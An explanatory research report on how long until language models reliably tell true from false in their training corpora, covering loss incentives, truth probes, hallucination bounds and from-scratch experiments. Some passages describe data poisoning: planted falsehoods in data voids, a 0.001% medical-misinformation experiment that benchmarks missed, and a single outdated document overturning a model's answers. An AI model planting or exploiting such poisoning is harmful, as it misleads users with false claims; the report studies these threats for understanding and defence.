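# How long until language models reliably separate true from false information in their training data

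## What the question asks and how success would be measured

A language model is a computer program that produces text one piece at a time. It acquires most of its abilities from a training corpus, a body of text that can contain trillions of words. Developers collect much of that text from the public web, which contains encyclopaedia articles and scientific papers as well as rumours, novels, old news, advertising and deliberate lies, usually without labels to distinguish them. Models trained on this mixture answer many factual questions correctly but also repeat some of the falsehoods. How long it will take before they reliably separate true from false information depends on how the task is defined, because some versions of it are much closer to being solved than others.

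### How a model learns from a corpus

Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. The model reads a stretch of tokens and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training program then looks up the actual next token and computes the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that token. The loss is zero if the probability was 1, and it grows without limit as the probability approaches 0. The program then slightly adjusts the model's weights, which are millions or billions of numbers, in the direction that reduces this loss, and moves on to more text.

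This first and largest stage is pretraining. Most companies keep its details private, but the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) publishes the data and code of its Olmo models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, followed by "midtraining" on 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and question answering. Post-training then shapes how the model answers. The model imitates example answers, then learns from pairs of better and worse answers, then receives rewards, many of them for answers that can be checked automatically. The 32-billion-parameter version took about 56 days to train, including roughly nine days of post-training. Fine-tuning means any further training of an existing model on a smaller set of text.

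Nothing in the pretraining loss refers to truth. Suppose thirteen documents state the year in which a bridge opened. Ten give 1912, three give 1921, and nothing else distinguishes them. If the model assigns probability *q* to 1912 and 1 − *q* to 1921, its total loss on those thirteen tokens is

L(*q*) = −10 ln *q* − 3 ln(1 − *q*).

Setting the derivative to zero gives 10/*q* = 3/(1 − *q*), so the loss is lowest at *q* = 10/13, about 0.77, where it equals 7.0. A model that put 0.99 on 1912 would have a loss of 13.9, even if 1912 were the right year. If 1921 were right, the loss would still be lowest with 0.77 on 1912. The objective rewards predicting each date in proportion to how often it occurs.

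In *Where Knowledge Collides*, Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026) continued training four models on short biographies of invented people. For 1,000 of these people, the training data included two versions of the biography that disagreed about a university or an employer. In the last layers of GPT-2 XL, an older model with 1.5 billion parameters, uncertainty about the answer rose as probability moved to the competing version. In a copy trained on one version per person, uncertainty kept falling toward zero.

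The bridge example changes if the documents differ in a way the model can detect. Suppose the three that give 1921 all come from one careless travel site with a recognisable style. The model can now reduce its loss from 7.0 to almost nothing by predicting 1921 after that style and 1912 everywhere else. So the objective rewards telling kinds of document apart. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) applies the same reasoning to truth. If true statements tend to appear alongside other true statements, inferring whether a passage is truthful makes its next words easier to predict. But the objective still doesn't reward answering 1912 when a user simply asks.

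*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) shows that a model trained on an error-free corpus would still produce errors, because some facts follow no pattern. If a fifth of the birthdays in a corpus appear only once, for example, we should expect the pretrained model to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. Most tests of factual answers count these errors the same way as errors learned from false text.

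### The kinds of unwanted text

It is hard to measure how much of a corpus is false. *Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining* (2025) used a language model to sort 10,000 real training documents. The model found a factual error in 1.81% of them and none in 66.74%, and judged that factuality was undefined for the remaining 31.44%. The first figure is probably too low, since a model acting as judge will tend to miss errors it would make itself. The last figure matters more here, because it means that nearly a third of ordinary training text can't be sorted into true and false.

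The unwanted part comes in several kinds, which differ in what would give them away.

*Scattered errors* are slips, typos and bad guesses with no common rule behind them. One wrong date does not help to predict the next, and other documents often contradict it. Text written by models may be adding to these errors. In the same bootstrapping project, 15.09% of the model-generated documents in the smaller experiment contained factual errors, compared with 8.65% in the larger. Those documents were made for training, so the rates may not apply to the web, but the web contains a lot of model-written text. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, estimate that about 24% of crawlable pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026, and that the share had been growing by 8.1 percentage points a year.

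*Outdated claims* were accurate when someone wrote them, and only a date distinguishes them from current ones. Even a recent web crawl contains them, because it picks up old copies of pages. *Dated Data* (2024) found that over 80% of the Wikipedia documents in one public training set, RedPajama, were versions from before 2023, although the set also included a newer copy taken directly from Wikipedia. As a result, according to Ai2's *Tracing knowledge cutoffs* (2025), a model's effective cutoff on a topic is often well before the date its developer gives.

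*Fiction and satire* are untrue on purpose, and most readers want models to learn from them. *Generative AI & Fictionality* (2026) compared two versions of BERT, an early language model, and found that training on novels improved prediction of words such as "you" and "could", even in Wikipedia articles. *Common misconceptions* are harder to spot, since people repeat them sincerely and in the same tone as facts. TruthfulQA, a 2021 test that Lin, Hilton and Evans built around these misconceptions, calls them "imitative falsehoods" when a model repeats them, because a model that predicts human text well will reproduce them.

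*Spam* includes text that expresses no author's belief. Some site owners run Nepenthes, a tool that traps web crawlers in a maze of pages filled with statistically generated nonsense. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) reports that one such page reached FineWeb, a widely used public corpus, whose language filter had scored it as English with a confidence of 0.985. Such filters evidently don't test whether text makes sense. The study's reproduction of FineWeb's cleaning steps let through 3.0% of archived maze pages.

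*Planted falsehoods* are false claims that someone puts into training data so that models will repeat them. *How to Manage Misinformation in Large Language Models* (Ferentinos, Tubiana and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "data voids", obscure topics with so little text that a hostile group can easily become the leading source. A careful planter also creates a consistent falsehood, a set of false statements that fit together or follow one rule. This removes the contradictions that reveal scattered errors.

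### Why accurate and desired are different properties

A model should be able to explain what a conspiracy theory claims, recognise it when a user partly quotes it, and set out the evidence against it, without asserting it. If a developer deleted every document about the theory, the model would never bring it up, but it also couldn't recognise, explain or rebut it. Text can also be accurate but undesirable as training data. *Going over Fine Web with a Fine-Tooth Comb* (2025) lists personal data and copyrighted passages, along with misinformation, among the undesirable contents of web corpora.

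An experiment with toxic language, not falsehood, provides evidence that deletion has this drawback. In *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*, Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) mixed Reddit posts that had failed a toxicity filter into the last four billion training tokens of a one-billion-parameter model. Versions trained on only the harmless sentences from those posts became no better at recognising toxic comments. Including the toxic sentences improved recognition, but with ordinary training it also made the model generate more toxic text. For scams, Ferentinos and colleagues recommend keeping some descriptions, with context, and cutting the repetitions.

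### Where separation can happen

A model can treat true and false text differently at three points, and evidence about one of them says little about the others.

The earliest is *the weight update*. Wang and colleagues labelled each token and, in one variant, set the loss to zero on toxic tokens but kept them as context for later ones. The model thus learned to predict what follows toxic text without learning to produce toxic text itself. It recognised toxic comments better than the ordinarily trained version, and its own output was less toxic. To apply this method to falsehoods, a person or program would first have to label the false passages, which is much of the original problem.

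A model can also separate true from false information in *what it represents*. As it processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. A truth probe is a simple classifier that predicts from these activations whether a statement is true. A probe can succeed even if the model has absorbed as much false text as true text.

The last point is *the model's answers*. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) compared probes with answers in six pretrained models and their post-trained versions. Probes for the truth of plain and negated statements scored at or near the maximum in every model, but several pretrained models did not use this information in their answers. Post-training fixed this. On a different task, telling human from AI-written German texts, probes again did well, but post-training made the answers worse on average. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (Hossain, Saha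 and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap for outdated facts by asking four pretrained models who holds some office. In 4–10% of the cases where a model could produce the current holder's name, it preferred the previous holder. Adding a date to the question brought out the current name in 61–81% of these errors.

### Five partial goals

There is no standard scale for measuring progress on this problem. The five goals below, and their order, are a working scheme devised for this report. They run roughly from tests that alert the model to a possible falsehood to situations in which it gets no such warning.

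1. **Recognising false statements when asked.** The test is a balanced set of true and false statements, some of them negated. The criterion has two parts, the share of false statements the model calls false and the share of true ones it calls true, because a model that rejects everything would score perfectly on the first alone. Fiction needs a category of its own, as in *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2025), which files statements about invented cities and drugs under "neither".

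2. **Preferring what is true to what sounds true.** Here the corpus contains both versions of a claim, and the criterion is that the model gives the correct one more probability than its share of the corpus would predict, including where the false one is commoner or more fluent. Scoring takes some care. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, points out that if an error can take ten forms, a model that merely copies frequencies gives 0.5 to the right answer and 0.05 to each wrong one, and so wins every head-to-head comparison without preferring anything. Krestnikov therefore divides the probability of the correct answer by the summed probability of the correct answer and all possible wrong ones. When right and wrong solutions are equally frequent, pure copying scores exactly 0.5.

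3. **Learning more from reliable sources.** Two sources disagree equally often, and one has a record of being right elsewhere in the corpus. The criterion is how much more often the model adopts that source's version on new points. Style must not do the work. *Formality is Favored* (2024) trained models on ten styles of text that contradicted one another about the same characters, and the models favoured scientific reports and Wikipedia-like prose. A fair test therefore also puts the false version in the formal style.

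4. **Resisting consistent falsehoods.** The measure is the belief rate, the share of test questions that a model answers as if a given claim were true; it implies nothing about inner experience. The model passes if its belief rate stays close to that of an otherwise identical model whose corpus lacked the false set. Direct questions are not enough. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, follow earlier work in checking whether a false claim also affects reasoning several steps away, whether it survives a challenge, and whether the model represents it internally as it does real knowledge.

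5. **Answering reliably in use.** The questions come from real users, and many take a falsehood for granted. *How to Protect Yourself from 5G Radiation?* (2025) collected 222 such queries from social media, built on 58 false claims. The criterion is the share of answers that assert or go along with something false, reported together with the rate of abstention (answering that one does not know), since a model that always abstains makes no false claims and is useless.

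Success on the first goal does not guarantee success on the fifth. *Shared Imagination* (2024) gave models of that time paragraphs about invented concepts. The models often answered no when asked whether the concept was real. They chose "the concept does not exist" much less often when it was one of the options in a multiple-choice question about the same sort of paragraph.

### What "reliably" has to specify

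A forecast that models will do any of this "reliably" by some year is meaningless without an error rate. Small differences in that rate matter. If an answer contains ten independent claims and each is 99% likely to be right, about one answer in ten will have an error. At 99.9% per claim, about one in a hundred will.

A measure of success also has to name a range of topics. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (2026) tested twelve models on facts that had been overturned. All of them scored at or near the top of the scale on long-settled reversals. On recent ones, accuracy fell to 0.87 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 0.61 for a small Qwen model, so whether a model appears to succeed can depend on how recently the facts changed. The collection behind *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026) is a useful yardstick for breadth. It contains 251,326 claims in 51 languages, all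 reviewed by professional fact-checkers. Older test sets often draw on a single organisation, and one popular set covers only political claims.

The difficulty also depends on whether the false text is ordinary web noise or was planted by an adversary. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* summarises an experiment by Alber and colleagues in which medical misinformation made up 0.001% of the training data. Harmful completions rose by 4.8%, but scores on standard benchmarks did not change, so a developer relying on those benchmarks would not have noticed the harm. An adversary can also supply false text once the model is in use. In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, GPT-5.5 answered at least 92% of the questions correctly unaided, but one outdated document overturned 74 of its 83 correct medical answers.

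A testable forecast might be that, by the end of a given year, the best publicly available model will assert a falsehood in fewer than one in a thousand answers, even when an opponent has planted up to 0.001% of its training corpus. The questions would be drawn from fact-checked claims in fifty languages, including claims from the past twelve months. Without the opponent and the recent claims, the expected date would be much earlier.

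## What theory says about learning truth from mixed text

In the bridge example, a model could recognize the unreliable documents by the travel site's style. Many falsehoods come without such a clue, and then the only sign that a document is unreliable is that some of its statements are wrong. Theorists have worked out when the training loss rewards a model for learning to use this sign. They have also proved lower bounds on the errors a pretrained model will make, and some have concluded that errors are inevitable.

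### Why tracking truth can lower the loss

The "truth co-occurrence hypothesis," which Ravfogel and colleagues named in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, is that true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false statements near other false ones. For example, a claim that the Earth is flat is more likely than usual to appear after a claim that the moon landing was a hoax.

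One theoretical study defines a miniature corpus to measure how much a model gains by tracking truth. Each example has the form *x y x′ y′*, where *x* and *x′* are subjects ("the capital city of France") and *y* and *y′* are attributes ("Paris"). Every subject has one correct attribute. With probability ρ, both attributes in an example are correct. Otherwise, the program that generates the corpus draws both at random from the *K* possible attributes. The wording is the same in both cases.

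Now take a model that has memorised all the correct attributes and has to predict *y′*. Suppose first that it ignores whether *y* was correct. The best it can do is to give the correct *y′* a probability of ρ + (1 − ρ)/*K*, and each wrong one (1 − ρ)/*K*. When *K* is large, its average loss is close to

−ρ log ρ − (1 − ρ) log[(1 − ρ)/*K*] = *H*₂(ρ) + (1 − ρ) log *K*.

If the model instead infers the result of the coin toss from the first pair, its loss is zero on true examples and log *K* on false ones, where every attribute is equally likely. That averages (1 − ρ) log *K*. The saving is the difference,

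*H*₂(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ),

which is the binary entropy of ρ, measured in bits. It is the uncertainty in one toss of the coin, and the toss is all that the second model has and the first lacks.

When half the examples are true (ρ = 0.5), the saving is 1 bit per example. It falls to about 0.47 bits at ρ = 0.9 and about 0.08 at ρ = 0.99, so the pressure to track truth weakens as falsehoods become rare. At ρ = 0.99 a model still saves 6.6 bits on each false example, but only one example in a hundred is false, and the saving on true ones is almost zero. Cleaning a corpus therefore removes falsehoods but also weakens the pressure to learn what distinguishes them from true statements.

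The calculation assumes that truth clusters perfectly. Ravfogel and colleagues tested whether it clusters at all in real text, using 2,913 news articles in which annotators had labelled whether each mentioned event happened. Of the mentions labelled with certainty, 2.09% were false. Both mentions were false in 0.09% of pairs from the same article, about twice the 0.044% expected by chance.

This support is weak for two reasons. The labels concern events, so an accurate report that a strike did not take place could count as a false mention. Falsehoods also cluster only weakly. One false mention raises the chance that another in the same article is false from 2.1% to about 4.3%, whereas in the miniature corpus it would make another false mention nearly certain. Knowing whether one mention is false therefore removes less than a thousandth of a bit of uncertainty about another, compared with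 0.15 bits if the same share of falsehoods clustered perfectly. Clues add up over a long article, and falsehoods probably cluster more on conspiracy sites than in news, but nobody has measured how large the incentive is across a whole web corpus.

The researchers also trained a small transformer, the type of network behind almost all current language models, on a version of the miniature corpus with 512 subjects and ρ = 0.99. Within about 1,000 batches of 128 examples, it had memorised the correct attributes and predicted them with near certainty in true and false examples alike. Its activations began to separate true examples from false ones only after about 7,500 batches, or roughly a million examples, and the change was abrupt.

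The network separates true from false by comparing the attribute it has memorised for *x* with the attribute that actually follows. It combines the two with opposite signs, so if they match, they largely cancel and leave a short vector. The network then rescales its vectors to a standard length, which magnifies the rest of the signal and makes the next prediction more confident. A mismatch leaves a long vector and a less confident prediction. The separation took longer to appear when ρ was higher. It still appeared at 0.999, but not in a fully trained network at 1, where there was nothing false to detect. Transformers with up to nine layers went through the same two phases when trained on pairs of short English sentences that were either both true or both false.

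Separating true from false statements helps the network predict false text. Once the separation appeared, the network gave the correct attribute less probability after a false pair, which lowers the loss. Llama 3 8B, a much larger model from Meta, behaves similarly. When a statement about which language someone speaks came after two false sentences, the correct answer was 4.55 times less likely than after two true ones. Shifting the model's activations in the direction that distinguishes true from false statements tended to make the correct answer more likely again. The activations contained information about what was true, but in normal use it helped the model continue unreliable text with more of the same, which doesn't help a user whose question contains a false premise.

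In the miniature corpus, the "true" attribute is simply the one that occurs most often with its subject. The errors are scattered, so no single wrong attribute appears as often. If most documents about a subject repeated the same misconception, the mechanism would classify the misconception as true and the correction as false.

### Errors that a perfect corpus would leave

A model trained on an error-free corpus is still prone to errors about facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, call these facts arbitrary and prove a lower limit on the rate of such errors. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) gives the example of the publication year of *The Shining*, which a model can learn only from text that states it. The limit does not apply to systematic facts. For example,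 a model that has learned how numbers work can judge whether 17 is less than 252,395 without having seen the comparison.

The proof applies to calibrated models. In the sense used here, a model is calibrated if the claims it generates with probability *z* make up, on average, a share *z* of the claims in real text. For a training set of *n* documents, the bound holds with at least 99% probability:

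share of generated claims that are false ≥ *M* − miscalibration − 300*F*/*H* − 7/√*n*.

*M* is the number of facts that appear exactly once in the training data, divided by *n*. *F* is the number of true claims of the relevant kind, and *H* is the number of plausible false ones. For facts like birthdays or lunch orders, *H* is far larger than *F* and *n* is large, so the last two terms are small.

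Alan Turing and I. J. Good showed that the share of a sample made up of items that appear exactly once is a good estimate of the chance that the next draw will be new. A calibrated model must therefore give claims absent from its training data a total probability roughly equal to the share of facts that appear there only once. Nothing in the data distinguishes the true claims among these from the false ones, and the false ones are far more numerous, so nearly all of that probability goes to falsehoods. A larger corpus may not help much because, as Kalai and Vempala note, in many natural distributions a constant fraction of items appears exactly once, however large the sample.

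Kalai and colleagues later extended the argument to questions, to answers such as "I don't know", and to errors of every kind. They did this by showing that generating valid text is at least as hard as recognising it. Take all plausible texts and divide them into valid ones, *V*, and errors, *E*. Build a test in which half the items come from the training distribution, which they assume to be error-free, and half are errors chosen at random. Any language model can take this test if we count a text as "valid" whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of possible errors. Then

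error rate in generation ≥ 2 × (error rate on the test) − |*V*|/|*E*| − δ,

where δ measures miscalibration. It is the difference between the total probability that the model gives to the texts above the threshold and the share of training text that they make up.

In the proof, every error that the test wrongly accepts has a model probability above 1/|*E*|, so the model generates these errors at least as often as a random draw from *E* would. The valid texts that the test wrongly rejects each have a model probability of at most 1/|*E*|, and together at most |*V*|/|*E*|. If these texts are common in the training distribution, the model must have assigned the missing probability either to errors, which raises the error rate, or to texts above the threshold, which raises δ.

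For arbitrary facts this leads to a bound in terms of the singleton rate, *sr*, which is the number of questions answered exactly once in the training data divided by the number of training examples, *N*. With at least 99% probability,

error rate ≥ *sr* − 2/|*E*| − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ,

where |*E*| is now the smallest number of wrong answers to any one question. Imagine 100 million statements of people's birthdays, 20 million of them about people whose birthday appears nowhere else. Then *sr* is 0.2 and each question has 364 wrong answers. The bound is 0.2 − 0.0055 − 0.0146 − δ, so a calibrated model gets at least 18.0% of birthdays wrong. A matching upper bound shows that a calibrated model could keep its errors to about 20.1%. With a million statements instead of 100 million, the same formula guarantees only 7.7%.

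Neither proof deals with false text in the corpus. Kalai and colleagues list it as a separate cause of error, under the heading "garbage in, garbage out", and expect it to push error rates above their bounds. Their bounds therefore describe a model whose developer has already separated true from false perfectly, and don't measure how hard that is. They do imply that solving the separation problem would not put an end to false answers.

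A model can avoid the lower bound by abstaining. If few training texts abstain, a model that always does so has a δ close to 1, and the bound falls below zero. The same paper describes a program that answers a fixed list of questions from a database, does sums with a calculator and otherwise abstains. It never hallucinates, but it is badly calibrated as a model of text. Pretraining discourages this behaviour. If δ is not zero, the model can reduce its loss by scaling the probabilities above the threshold up or down, so training drives δ towards zero. Post-training does not have this constraint. GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. Whether post-training teaches a model to abstain depends on how developers score its answers.

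The bounds are too imprecise to predict a particular model's error rate. Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, considered treating the earlier bound as an equation, but the sizes of its terms varied widely with the type of model, its capacity and the data. They kept only the qualitative relation between facts seen once, miscalibration and false output.

### When a false system is as consistent as the true one

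In a variant of the miniature corpus, someone plants falsehoods that follow a rule of their own, giving every subject one definite wrong attribute instead of a random one. A model that can tell which rule applies predicts *y′* perfectly, while one that cannot has a loss of *H*₂(ρ), so the saving is the same as before. But *H*₂(ρ) is symmetric, with *H*₂(0.9) equal to *H*₂(0.1), so every loss would stay the same if the true and false rules traded places. Training rewards the model for learning that there are two systems and which documents belong to each, but the loss doesn't depend on which system is true. The true rule can stand out if it is more common, but not by being simpler, since a consistent set of falsehoods can be compressed just as easily.

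Computer scientists have studied an abstract form of this problem since 1967, when E. Mark Gold described it as a game. A "language" in this game is any infinite set of strings, and we can think of it as the set of all true statements in some possible world. An opponent picks one language from a known collection and reveals its members one at a time, and the learner has to work out which language it is. Gold and later Dana Angluin showed that this is impossible for most collections of interest. In 2024 Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan showed that an easier task is possible for any countable collection, meaning one whose languages can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. The learner can eventually produce only new, valid members of the language without identifying it.

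In their model, the opponent supplies only true strings. Raman and Raman (2025), in *Generation from Noisy Examples*, let the opponent insert a finite number of false strings at points unknown to the learner, and showed that the learner still succeeds for every countable collection. Mehrotra, Velegkas and colleagues (2025), in *Language Generation with Infinite Contamination*, allowed an endless supply of false strings, and proved that the learner then succeeds for every countable collection if and only if the share of false strings shrinks towards zero as the examples accumulate.

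The method ranks the candidate languages and moves a candidate down whenever that candidate fits the examples so far too poorly. The true language moves down only a limited number of times, while wrong ones keep falling. The learner then produces strings on which the top candidates agree. This cautious strategy may cover very little of the language. If the learner must also cover a fixed fraction of the language, it fails on some collections of languages when the false strings never stop, however rare they are.

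When the false share stays constant, even the cautious learner fails on some collections. In the simplest case, an opponent alternates between two languages with no strings in common, and the learner cannot tell which one to continue.

False text can prevent a learner from reliably producing true statements even when it makes up well under half of the examples. Suppose that up to 10% of the examples may be false, and that there are eleven rival accounts of the world. Divide all possible statements into eleven groups, and let each account reject a different group and accept the rest. If the examples come evenly from all the groups, each account counts only 9.1% of them as false, so all eleven fit the data. Every possible statement is false on one of the accounts, so the learner can't produce any statement that is certain to be true. Mehrotra and colleagues show that a 10% share of false examples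 is not enough to cause this failure when there are ten accounts or fewer.

A web corpus resembles the constant case more than the shrinking one. If 2% of web text is false, collecting ten times as much of it leaves 2% false. So on this theory, more text of the same quality does not let a learner determine which system is true. Neither does presenting easy examples before hard ones, as many developers do. In the version of the game with that ordering, the learner can cover a fixed fraction of the language if the false share shrinks to zero, but it still fails for some collections if the share is constant.

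How far these results apply to real models is uncertain. The theorems assume the worst possible opponent and a learner that sees only strings, with no dates, sources or means of checking anything. In real text, a false claim may also conflict with much of what is written on related subjects. A false claim about how a drug works has to coexist with chemistry textbooks, case reports and dosage tables, and someone planting it would have to rewrite much of that material to make the false system as consistent as the true one. Hardly any other text bears on an obscure person's birthday, so a few planted documents could match the evidence for the true date. Where the text supports the true and false versions equally, the information needed to decide between them has to come from outside it, through a label on the source, a person's correction or a measurement.

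### Whether errors are inevitable

A different set of proofs has led to headlines that hallucination can never be stopped. The best known is in *Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024), which treats a language model as any computer program that always finishes and returns a string. The paper represents the truth as a function *f* that assigns each question exactly one correct answer. A model hallucinates if its answer differs from *f*'s on even one question.

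The proof uses Georg Cantor's method of diagonalisation. It numbers all the models in some class, including every stage of their training, and all possible questions. It then defines the correct answer to question 1 as anything other than what model 1 answers, the correct answer to question 2 as anything other than what model 2 answers, and so on, so every model is wrong at least once. In a variant, the correct answer to each question differs from the answers of all models numbered up to and including that question's number, so every model is wrong on infinitely many questions.

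The proof defines the "truth", a function *f*, as answers that the models on its list fail to give. Because *f* is also computable, some program outside the list answers every question correctly. The theorem rules out a single model that would be right under every possible assignment of answers to questions. Developers only need a model that is right about the actual world, and the proof gives no reason to think that the facts of this world were arranged to contradict that model.

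Later papers make the conclusion sound stronger. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) uses the same construction to argue that any learning system in an open-ended domain will inevitably hallucinate. *Hallucination as a Computational Boundary* (2025) gives an example of the kind of question involved, asking a model for a grammatical sentence it cannot generate. Any sentence the model produces is wrong because the model has just generated it, and a refusal also counts as a failure. Few users would call that a hallucination. There are questions that no program can answer, or that none can answer in a reasonable time, but a model can truthfully respond to those with "I don't know."

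Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accept the impossibility result but dispute its relevance. They even strengthen the result by constructing one standard of correctness on which every computable model fails infinitely often. But they point out that an infinite set of questions can have a tiny probability. For example, if half of all questions were one character long, a quarter two characters, an eighth three, and so on, there would be infinitely many questions longer than twenty characters, but they would come up less than once in a million times. They prove that, given enough good training data and some knowledge of how long inputs tend to be, a suitable training method can make the probability of error arbitrarily small.

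That theorem assumes good data, which a mixed corpus may not provide, and it doesn't guarantee that the amount required would be practical. But it shows that a model can be wrong on infinitely many questions and still have any error rate above zero, however small. The impossibility proofs therefore don't rule out a forecast that allows one false answer in a thousand. They also apply equally to the models of 2019 and any that might exist in 2050, so they can't help to decide between an early date and a late one.

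It is easier to estimate when models will be reliable for a particular use than in general. In *The Architecture of Errors*, Arbuzov, Mosbacker and colleagues (2026) prove that if a domain keeps producing new kinds of failure, no finite set of fixes will cover them all. But they argue that a product with a fixed task, a fixed set of documents and a fixed way of judging answers fails in a small number of recurring ways. In one set of programming problems, two types of error made up 86% of the failures of 14 models. Each further kind of failure is harder to find than the last, and they estimate that finding five more would take about fifteen times as many observed failures.

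If they are right, a contract-review tool could become reliable long before a general chatbot does. However, their evidence comes mostly from mistakes in code, mathematics and tool use, and they assume that each use has a finite list of failures. A model that has absorbed false claims from its training data may not fit that assumption, since each claim can be wrong in its own way.

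## Experiments that train models from scratch on mixed text

In theory, a model should discount scattered errors more easily than consistent falsehoods. To test this, researchers need to know how often each true and false statement occurs in the corpus, which nobody knows for web text. Some have therefore built small corpora and trained models on them from scratch. Others have tested large open models at many points in their pretraining, or taught finished models invented facts, to see when the ability to tell true from false appears.

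### The compression argument

A program can use a language model's predictions to compress text, and the lower the model's loss, the smaller the compressed file. Training therefore amounts to a search for a compact description of the corpus. Suppose a corpus contains 5,000 mathematical problems, each solved once correctly and once wrongly, with 16 possible wrong answers per problem. If the errors are random, recording them takes 4 bits per problem, or 20,000 bits in all. If every error comes from one false rule, such as expanding *a*(*b* + *c*) as *ab* + *c*, stating the rule once covers all 5,000. The correct answers also follow rules, so they take far fewer bits to describe than random errors, but no fewer than a consistent false system.

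Krestnikov writes the cost of describing such a corpus as

*L*(*T*₁) + *L*(*T*₂) + *L*(*z*) + Σ *L*(answer | its system),

where *T*₁ is the correct system, *T*₂ is the false one, and *z* lists which system produced each answer. The argument is that a model with limited capacity will learn the cheaper system better and give its answers more probability.

This reasoning concerns an ideal compressor, and no theorem connects it to how networks train. As in the bridge example, a perfectly trained model reproduces the frequencies in its training data, so if right and wrong solutions are equally common, it gives the right ones half of the probability. Any preference for the truth must then come from what is easier for an imperfect model to learn, and that preference may not grow as models improve.

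### Right and wrong solutions in equal numbers

Krestnikov tested the argument on models with 3.5 million to 86 million parameters, built like GPT-2. The main corpus contained 5,000 problems, each with one correct and one wrong solution. In one version, the wrong solution contained a random error, so that 3(2*x* + 5) − 4*x* might be simplified to 2*x* + 11 instead of 2*x* + 15. In the other, all wrong solutions to the same type of problem broke the same rule.

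The score is the share of probability that the model gives to the correct solution rather than to any possible error. A model that only copied the frequencies in its training text would score 50%. Against random errors, the 86-million-parameter model scored 59.0%.

Simpler measures make the preference look three to four times as large. When Krestnikov compared the correct solution with only the one error that the corpus contained, the correct solution had 77.6% of the probability and was the more likely of the two in 87.4% of problems. Such comparisons overstate the preference for the correct solution because the probability of an error is split among many forms, and they include only one.

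When the wrong answers in training data differ from one another, the correct answer can be the model's most likely output even if the model has no preference for the truth. This undermines attempts to measure such a preference, but it helps users. When Krestnikov had the 86-million-parameter models write out solutions, those trained on random errors solved 52.8% of the problems, compared with 35.5% for those trained on consistent errors. Many everyday errors in a corpus may therefore do little harm.

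Smaller models showed no preference on the main corpus. Their shares were 18.6%, 31.6% and 44.1% in order of size, although the correct solution won 72–89% of head-to-head comparisons. The shares were low because these models were bad at mathematics and spread probability over wrong answers of every kind, not because they preferred falsehoods. Even a 3.5-million-parameter model trained on error-free text scored only 64.1% on a similar test, where a perfect model would score 100%, so the measure could miss a weak preference at that size. On a second corpus, in which each problem appeared once, with either a right or a wrong solution, a preference was visible from 12 million parameters and reached 59.4% at 86 million.

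The preference for correct solutions also persisted when random errors outnumbered them. With four different errors for every correct solution, the 86-million-parameter model scored 36.1%, whereas a model that copied the frequencies in its training data would score 20%.

When the errors instead followed a single false rule, the models had no measurable preference for the correct rule at any size. Correct solutions on the main corpus received between 43.5% and 48.8% of the probability, depending on model size. Krestnikov attributes the shortfall below 50% to the wrong solutions being slightly shorter, since a shorter string tends to get more probability.

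### When the errors are predictable

In the first version of the study, from March 2026, Krestnikov claimed that the preference for truth grows with the complexity of the false system, but has since withdrawn two experiments as evidence for this.

One experiment used several false rules and assigned them to problems at random. As the number of rules rose from two to ten, the share of comparisons in which the smallest models preferred the correct solution rose from 79.1% to 90.1%, but the correct solution's share of the total fell from 47.8% to 38.7%. The other experiment kept a single system of errors and raised the number of constants needed to describe it from 1 to 64. In models with 86 million parameters, the correct solution's share against the one error in the corpus rose from 55.6% to 71.8%, but its share against all possible errors fell slightly, from 55.6% to 51.3%. In both experiments,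 the added complexity split the incorrect share among more alternatives. Compression remains a plausible motive for the experiments, but they did not show that it causes the preference for correct solutions.

The second experiment also had an exception. With only one constant, the false system was as simple as a consistent rule can be, yet models of every size assigned more than half of the probability to the correct solutions. Some consistent falsehoods may therefore be easier to reject than others, but it isn't clear which property makes them so.

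A later experiment varied how predictable the errors were while keeping the list of possible errors fixed. Each wrong answer to a multiplication problem was off by one of ten listed amounts. In one corpus, the last digit of one of the numbers in the problem determined the amount, a pattern that a model can learn. In another, the sum of all the numbers in the problem determined it. That is also a fixed rule, but the models never learned it. The table gives the correct answer's share of the probability, in percent, on problems the models had not seen.

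| How the corpus chooses the wrong answer | 418M | 474M | 1.12B | 2.16B | 3.08B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 56.8 | 54.9 | 55.5 | 54.5 | 56.6 |
| By one false rule | 50.2 | 49.9 | 49.5 | 50.7 | 49.3 |
| By one digit | 44.7 | 43.4 | 43.8 | 43.1 | 43.7 |
| By the sum of all the numbers | 56.1 | 54.8 | – | 53.2 | 54.6 |

At 474 million parameters, the share fell from about 55% to about 43% when the model could learn which error to expect. The rule based on the sum had almost the same effect as random errors, so the result depended on whether the model could predict the error, not on whether a rule existed. When the choice of error depended on two or three digits, which is harder to learn, the share was close to 49%.

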